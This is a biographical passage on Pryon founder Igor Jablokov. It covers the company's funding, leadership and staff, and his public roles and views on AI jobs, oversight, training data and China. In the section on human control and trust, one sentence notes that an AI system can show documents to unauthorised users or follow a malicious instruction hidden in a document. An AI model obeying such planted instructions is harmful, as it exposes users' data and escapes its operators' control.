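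In November 2025 Pryon applied for four trademarks: "Super Compute Memory", the abbreviation SCM, and versions with "Proprietary" and "Sovereign" in the name. GleanMark's listing describes the service as "memory as a service", software that organises an AI system's memory for knowledge management. A language model does not retain a conversation after it ends unless other software stores the information and supplies it later. A searchable index of documents already does much of this storage and retrieval, so "memory" may be partly a new name for what Pryon had been selling. The applications also mention distributing memory in "cartridges", perhaps packages that customers could install on their own machines. The listing showed all four applications as pending, and they do not show whether anyone has bought the product.

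### The money

Pryon has announced or disclosed four rounds of investment, worth about $136 million in total.

| Date | Round | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Seed | $4.5 million | Rise of the Rest, Greycroft, Two Sigma Ventures, BootstrapLabs, Engage |
| June 2019 | Series A | $20 million | Rise of the Rest, Breyer Capital, Greycroft, Digital Alpha Advisors |
| September 2021 | Equity round | Nearly $12 million | 28 investors, including Micron Ventures and Steel Perlot |
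| September 2023 | Series B | $100 million | US Innovative Technology Fund |

Pryon's seed investors included Engage, a fund backed by a group of large companies, according to Global Venturing. WRAL TechWire names Triangle Angel Partners and Carolina Angel Network as early local investors.

Jablokov described the 2021 round as "mostly a strategic access round", because several investors wanted to use the software. They included the venture arms of the memory-chip maker Micron and of UNC Rex, a hospital group in Raleigh. Samuel Palmisano, a former chief executive of IBM, also invested. In Allam's interview, the money is described as part of a Series B, but Pryon gave that name to the much larger round two years later.

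According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Pryon Raises $100 Million Led by Billionaire Thomas Tull* (2023), Jablokov said that about 80% of that later $100 million round came from the US Innovative Technology Fund, which Tull chairs. The fund invests in technology with both commercial and government uses, and had already backed the defence companies Anduril and Shield AI. Bloomberg's unnamed sources valued Pryon at more than $500 million, and a source told Axios it was worth between $500 million and $750 million. If these valuations include the new money, the investors received between 13% and 20% of the company.

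Pryon may have raised a further, smaller round. VCBacked's *Pryon* (2025), a page on a site that compiles funding data, lists a convertible note in December 2025 but gives no amount. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares at a later round, which lets a company raise money without agreeing on a valuation first. The entry is plausible because Pryon had said early that year that it expected to raise more capital, but the site is the only source for it.

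### JD Vance's part

The future US vice president JD Vance helped Pryon raise its Series A, though accounts disagree about which firm he represented. Business North Carolina says he was working at Peter Thiel's firm, Mithril Capital, when the firm invested in Pryon in 2019. But Fortune (2024) reported that Vance had left Mithril in 2017 for Revolution, the Washington firm of AOL co-founder Steve Case. He was managing partner of Revolution's Rise of the Rest Seed Fund, which invested in start-ups outside the usual technology centres, until shortly before January 2020, according to Axios' *J.D. Vance launches VC fund for startups beyond Silicon Valley* (2020).

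Those dates fit the Series A, which Pryon (2019) announced that June with Rise of the Rest as lead investor. The announcement mentions neither Vance nor Mithril. In his 2023 letter, Jablokov wrote that Rise of the Rest and Breyer Capital led the round together. He was therefore almost certainly describing Vance's work for Rise of the Rest when he told Business North Carolina that Vance "led our Series A round", and the magazine named the wrong employer.

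The Potomac Institute's biography adds to the confusion by describing a round of "$2100 million" led by "JD Vance's Rise of the US Innovative TechnologyRest Fund". Someone seems to have only partly changed a sentence about the $20 million Series A into one about the $100 million Series B. Vance did not lead the Series B, since he was already a senator by then and Tull's fund supplied most of the money.

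Vance also sat on Pryon's board for two years before his election to the Senate in November 2022. Jablokov said Vance introduced the company to other investors and that the two were still in contact in early 2025. Zonebourse's *J. D. Vance*, a page on a financial data site, still lists him as a director, but he was not on the full board that Pryon named in September 2023.

### Customers and staff

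In 2019 VentureBeat probably mistook an investor's partners for Pryon's customers. It named AT&T, Delta, Goldman Sachs, the Home Depot, UPS and others as clients, but Pryon's announcement lists the same names, in the same order, as corporate partners of the Engage fund, one of its investors. Hypepotamus reported at the time that Pryon had completed several pilots, had at least half a dozen in progress and was preparing one company-wide deployment. Engage may still have helped Pryon find a customer in Georgia-Pacific, which was one of the fund's partners.

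In 2021 Jablokov said that Pryon had more pilot projects than employees and that this was its first year of revenue from software in regular use. Two years later SiliconANGLE named Dell, Nvidia and Westinghouse as clients. Pryon also said that government agencies used its software, but did not name them in its funding announcement or in Jablokov's letter. Business North Carolina wrote that fewer than 15% of software start-ups reach $10 million in annual revenue within a decade and that Pryon was "ahead of that target", which could mean that it had passed $10 million or only that it was on course to. Even at $10 million a year, a $500 million valuation would be fifty times revenue, so investors in 2023 were paying mainly for expected growth.

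Pryon had 20 employees in mid-2019. Jablokov expected 30 to 40 by the end of that year, but the company still had only about 30 in 2021. It had more than 100 by September 2023 and about the same number in early 2025. Fewer than ten worked in Raleigh, where Pryon had its headquarters in a shared office building. Most of the others were in the north-eastern United States.

### From chief executive to chairman

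Chris Mahl joined Pryon in 2021 as president and chief revenue officer. He had worked for Oracle, Salesforce and Informatica, and had helped to run Right Media, an online advertising exchange that Yahoo bought, according to Pryon's *Chris Mahl*. His experience was in selling products, whereas Jablokov had mostly built them. By September 2023 Mahl was president and chief operating officer, and Jablokov was still chief executive when he announced the Series B on 19 September.

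Business North Carolina's profile names Mahl as chief executive and Jablokov as chairman. The page is dated February 2026, but the text describes as recent the late January 2025 fall in Nvidia's shares, which followed the success of the Chinese AI service DeepSeek. Mahl therefore became chief executive between late September 2023 and early 2025.

Official biographies have been slow to reflect the change in leadership. The National Association of Corporate Directors and the Aspen Security Forum call Jablokov founder and chairman, while a page for UNC Charlotte's cybersecurity symposium calls him executive chairman in its heading and CEO in the first sentence below it. An executive chairman usually still helps run the company, but an ordinary chairman may only lead the board.

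Jablokov credited Mahl with turning Pryon from a "research and product driven" company into one led by its clients. The change of chief executive fits that shift, since Pryon had spent its first four years mainly on research and now had to sell to large organisations. In 2021 Jablokov said potential buyers were approaching him but he wanted to build an independent company. By early 2025, however, he was hiring people with experience at public companies and preparing Pryon for either a stock market listing or a sale.

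## Fellowships, advisory posts and public positions on AI

Jablokov took up several public roles between the sale of Yap in 2011 and the founding of Pryon in 2017. The longest was as an entrepreneur-in-residence at the Blackstone Entrepreneurs Network in North Carolina. His profile on The Org, the only source that dates the post, lists it as running from 2012 to 2017.

The network, named after the investment firm that backed it, matched new companies around Raleigh, Durham and Chapel Hill with experienced founders. According to UNC's *Blackstone celebrates RTP partnership, foundation for future growth*, the network's 15 entrepreneurs-in-residence had together founded 46 companies and raised more than $1 billion for them. They looked for promising start-ups, and each one that joined met one of the entrepreneurs every month to work towards business milestones. It is unclear which start-ups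 Jablokov advised.

### The Eisenhower and Truman fellowships

Business North Carolina dates Jablokov's Eisenhower fellowship to 2013. Eisenhower Fellowships, a Philadelphia organisation, sends mid-career professionals abroad. Its recruitment letter for that year, which appears in the Harvard Club of the Research Triangle's *Eisenhower Fellowship Opportunity*, offered five weeks in one or two countries, with expenses paid and a programme built around each fellow's interests. The organisation chose eight to twelve people a year, aged 32 to 45 (Jablokov turned 38 in 2013), and had long recruited in the Raleigh area. In return, fellows had to bring back knowledge and contacts for their communities and identify "consequential outcomes" that would justify the expense.

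He received the Truman National Security fellowship in 2014. The fellowship appears from its name to be connected to the Truman National Security Project, a Washington organisation close to the Democratic Party that trains people for work on foreign and defence policy.

His biographies give the same purpose for both fellowships, but the wording has changed. GrepBeat's *The Download* (2019), from a Raleigh-area technology news site, describes him as exploring how entrepreneurship and venture capital could help in "addressing geopolitical concerns". The Potomac Institute's biography, written at least six years later, refers instead to "national security and geopolitical competition". The older phrase could cover encouraging start-ups in poor or unstable countries, for example, while the newer one suits the chairman of a company with government customers. No known report, article or talk from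 either fellowship shows what he studied or where he travelled, and no confirmation from the two organisations has surfaced.

### Mentoring and awards

By September 2019 Jablokov had also founded a chapter of Global Shapers, a World Economic Forum programme that organises young people into local groups called hubs. The Forum's biography of him also mentions the chapter, but neither it nor the others give the city or year. Under Global Shapers' 2025 rules, a hub starts with three people, must have at least 20 members after a year, and can have only one founder over 30, the "founding curator". Jablokov was already past 30 when he left IBM, so if similar rules applied when he founded the chapter, he was its founding curator.

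He mentored start-ups at the Alexa Accelerator, which the start-up programme Techstars ran with Amazon for voice technology companies, although he had no part in Amazon's development of Alexa. GrepBeat and Penn State's biography describe the mentoring as current in 2019 and 2020, while a MarketScale biography updated in December 2023 uses the past tense. The Aspen Security Forum's biography still uses the present tense, probably because it reuses old text.

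Business North Carolina says Jablokov served on advisory boards at Penn State and UNC Charlotte after the sale of Yap, but doesn't name the boards. Penn State says it named him an Outstanding Engineering Alumnus. The Potomac Institute says he also received a Distinguished Alumni Award from UNC Charlotte, and UNC Charlotte's biography says Speech Technology Magazine called him an "Industry Luminary".

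### The North Carolina AI Leadership Council

Jablokov's best-documented post is his seat on the North Carolina AI Leadership Council, which Governor Josh Stein created by executive order on 2 September 2025 to advise him and state agencies on AI strategy, policy and training. The Governor's Office's *Governor Stein Announces Executive Order on AI* (2025) lists "Igor Jablokov, Chairman, Pryon Inc." among the members, along with legislators, academics and executives from SAS and IBM. The governor appoints all 27 members to two-year terms, according to the office's *North Carolina AI Leadership Council*. In early 2025, Business North Carolina reported that Jablokov was on Stein's "science advisory team", which may have been a forerunner of the council.

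Jablokov attended the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's first meeting in November 2025, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2025). He also attended the January and April 2026 meetings but missed the one on 9 June, when the council adopted its main product, a roadmap with 25 recommendations. The June minutes record 16 votes in favour and one against, from Hannah Drummond of the state's AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. The governor's office released the roadmap on 1 July, according to its announcement, *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026).

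None of the minutes attribute a remark to Jablokov. He may have contributed more in the subcommittees, but *AI Leadership Council*, a page from the state's information technology department (NCDIT), lists eight of their 2026 meetings without minutes.

A seat on the council also creates a possible conflict of interest. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* recommends a marketplace of approved AI tools for state agencies by December 2026 and new ways of judging AI purchases by June 2027. Pryon sells AI to governments and could benefit from both. Staff reminded members in January to disclose any conflicts, though the minutes record no individual disclosures. Nothing in the roadmap favours Pryon, and parts of it could reduce the company's business. One subcommittee wanted AI that the state owned or controlled, to reduce its reliance on outside vendors, and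 the roadmap recommends that agencies consider whether building a system themselves would be better than buying one.

Jablokov's newest post is on the Board of Regents of the Potomac Institute, a think tank that tries to anticipate how science and technology will affect American security, according to its *Our Leadership*. Other regents include retired generals and former officials. The institute's *Board of Regents* did not list him in March 2026, so he probably joined later that year.

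### Jobs

Jablokov gave his fullest account of AI and employment to Allam in 2021. He called AI "more an augmentation" and did not think people would lose their jobs. He said it would disrupt those who did not know how to use it in their work, which made him responsible, as a supplier, for building tools that a factory safety supervisor or an intensive-care nurse would find easy to use. He also saw labour as scarce, saying that the country "can't grow humans any faster" and needed everyone fully engaged. He recommended the report of the National Security Commission on AI as a "stark reminder".

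However, a worker can learn to use AI well and still lose the job. Suppose ten people in a call centre learn to use a tool that lets each handle 25% more calls. Eight of them can now do the work of ten (10 ÷ 1.25). If the number of calls stays the same, the employer can dismiss two people who did what Jablokov advised. His prediction is more plausible for the intensive-care nurse, because a faster answer about a drug does not reduce the number of patients who need someone at the bedside. The effect on jobs therefore depends heavily on whether demand for the work grows, which workers can't control by learning new software.

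The council is less optimistic in its roadmap than Jablokov was. It expects AI to keep displacing workers, and says that AI will displace 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030. That number is misleading, because the World Economic Forum, whose survey it comes from, attributed the losses to several trends, including AI, and expected 170 million new jobs over the same period. But the council's reasoning does not depend on the number. One of its principles is to "ensure technology augments rather than replaces the workforce", which implies that the state has to work for augmentation. It recommends retraining for the workers most at risk, measures to discourage layoffs, and partial unemployment benefits for people whose hours are cut. Jablokov missed the vote, so his membership does not show that he has changed his mind since 2021.

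### Human control and trust

The Potomac Institute's biography states his views on controlling AI most clearly, though in the institute's words. His systems are meant to stay under people's control and to gain authority "only as performance is demonstrated over time", while the people responsible for a decision remain accountable for it. For example, an agency might first have an AI system draft replies to the public for an employee to approve, then let it send routine ones itself once it had a good record.

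This is a sensible rule, but it needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough. If a system makes no serious mistake in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 perfect replies, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 30 serious mistakes a day for a system that sends 10,000 replies daily. The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but a system given more authority usually handles different kinds of requests. A good record on address changes is weak evidence of how it will handle benefit appeals. The biography does not explain how he would set the threshold, or when a system should lose authority it has gained.

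According to the same biography, he judges trusted systems by "accuracy, scale, security, and speed". In 2025 he gave Business North Carolina a similar list, without scale, and spoke of having to "balance" the items. Scale and speed make a system useful, but they can also weaken human control. If checking a reply against its source takes two minutes, 10,000 replies a day would require more than 40 full-time checkers. An organisation that could not afford them would have to check a sample and send most replies unchecked.

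The biography also stresses "clear lineage from source to output", meaning that a user can trace an answer back to its source document. Pryon's product provides this, which helps protect against invented facts. But a system can cite the right page and still show it to someone who isn't authorized to see it, or follow a malicious instruction that an outsider has hidden in a document. An accurate citation also doesn't make a decision fair. The council's principles go further by calling for unbiased systems and for people to be able to challenge outcomes. In April its members discussed a right of appeal to a human when AI makes decisions about residents.

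### Creators' rights and privacy

Jablokov's strongest language is about the data companies use to train their models. He told Business North Carolina in 2025 that China's DeepSeek had pulled the "same stunt" as OpenAI and sucked in "the bone marrow of creatives". He asked why anyone should be able to do this for the economic gain of only some people. Both of his parents were artists, which may partly explain how strongly he feels. He did not say what he would do about it. A law requiring consent before training would have much larger effects than a fee paid to authors afterwards.

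The objection also applies to some of the technology his own company has used. One of Pryon's patents describes a system that relies in part on BERT, which Google trained partly on thousands of self-published books that researchers had collected without asking the authors. The patent does not show whether Pryon sells a product with BERT in it. But any company that offers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs a large language model, and most of those were trained on copyrighted text, so Pryon can benefit from other companies' use of writers' work even if it keeps its customers' documents out of training.

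Business North Carolina also describes him as sceptical of the largest technology companies' commitment to privacy. He has a commercial reason to be, since in 2021 he named Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that would try to corner Pryon's market. The concern is still reasonable. A hospital that runs software on its own machines does not have to rely on an outside provider's promises about patient records, although it must still protect those records from its own staff and from intruders. The plans of his earlier company, Yap, were less cautious. Yap intended to collect users' corrected messages to improve its speech recognition, a common practice, but the sort that makes people distrust large providers.

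Jablokov is not known to have replied to the charge that his principles favour what Pryon sells. The closest known reply is his remark to Allam that he felt "the gravity of the stewardship" when investors gave him money, and that he wanted to build products that had a positive influence on people at work.

### China and national security

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Jablokov told Business North Carolina that this was "absolutely overstated" and that he would prefer people to study the risks and opportunities quietly. Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 20% in a day and then recovered, which supports him a little, but share prices reflect expected chip sales and are a poor measure of which country is ahead.

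He was not dismissing competition with China. In 2021 he had recommended the report of the commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, which warned that the United States was unprepared to compete in AI. The two positions are compatible if he sees the contest as a long one that a single product release does not settle. Pryon also has a stake in that contest. He said Pryon had to work "at the nation-state level" as well as on devices the size of a thumb, and in 2024 the consulting firm Booz Allen included its work among ten emerging technologies for defence and national security. He has no known public position on autonomous weapons or on limiting chip exports to China.

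### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Jablokov has made no known statement on any particular AI law, or on whether Washington or the states should regulate AI. He was present when the question came up in January 2026, as the council discussed a federal order under which states could lose funding if their AI policies conflicted with the national framework. The roadmap proposes state legislation for 2027 that would set a duty of care towards children and basic privacy protections. The privacy measures fit his stated concerns, but that is weak evidence that he supports the whole package.

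Even less is known about his views on catastrophic risk. Business North Carolina says that he spent part of the years after Yap studying safeguards against AI's harmful effects, and that he takes seriously the threat AI poses to the United States, but it does not say what he thinks that threat is. He is not known to have discussed AI escaping human control or causing human extinction in any interview or article. The principle that a system should earn its authority would apply to such dangers, but the Potomac Institute presents it as a way to run AI inside organisations.

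Jablokov told Business North Carolina in 2025 that AI would let people talk to animals "within a decade". As a boy in Greece, he had seen a dolphin injured by a propeller and asked why he couldn't talk to it. Software may well learn to link particular calls to particular situations by then. Conversation would be much harder, because translation systems for human languages learned from huge amounts of text whose meaning people already knew, and nobody has anything comparable for dolphins.
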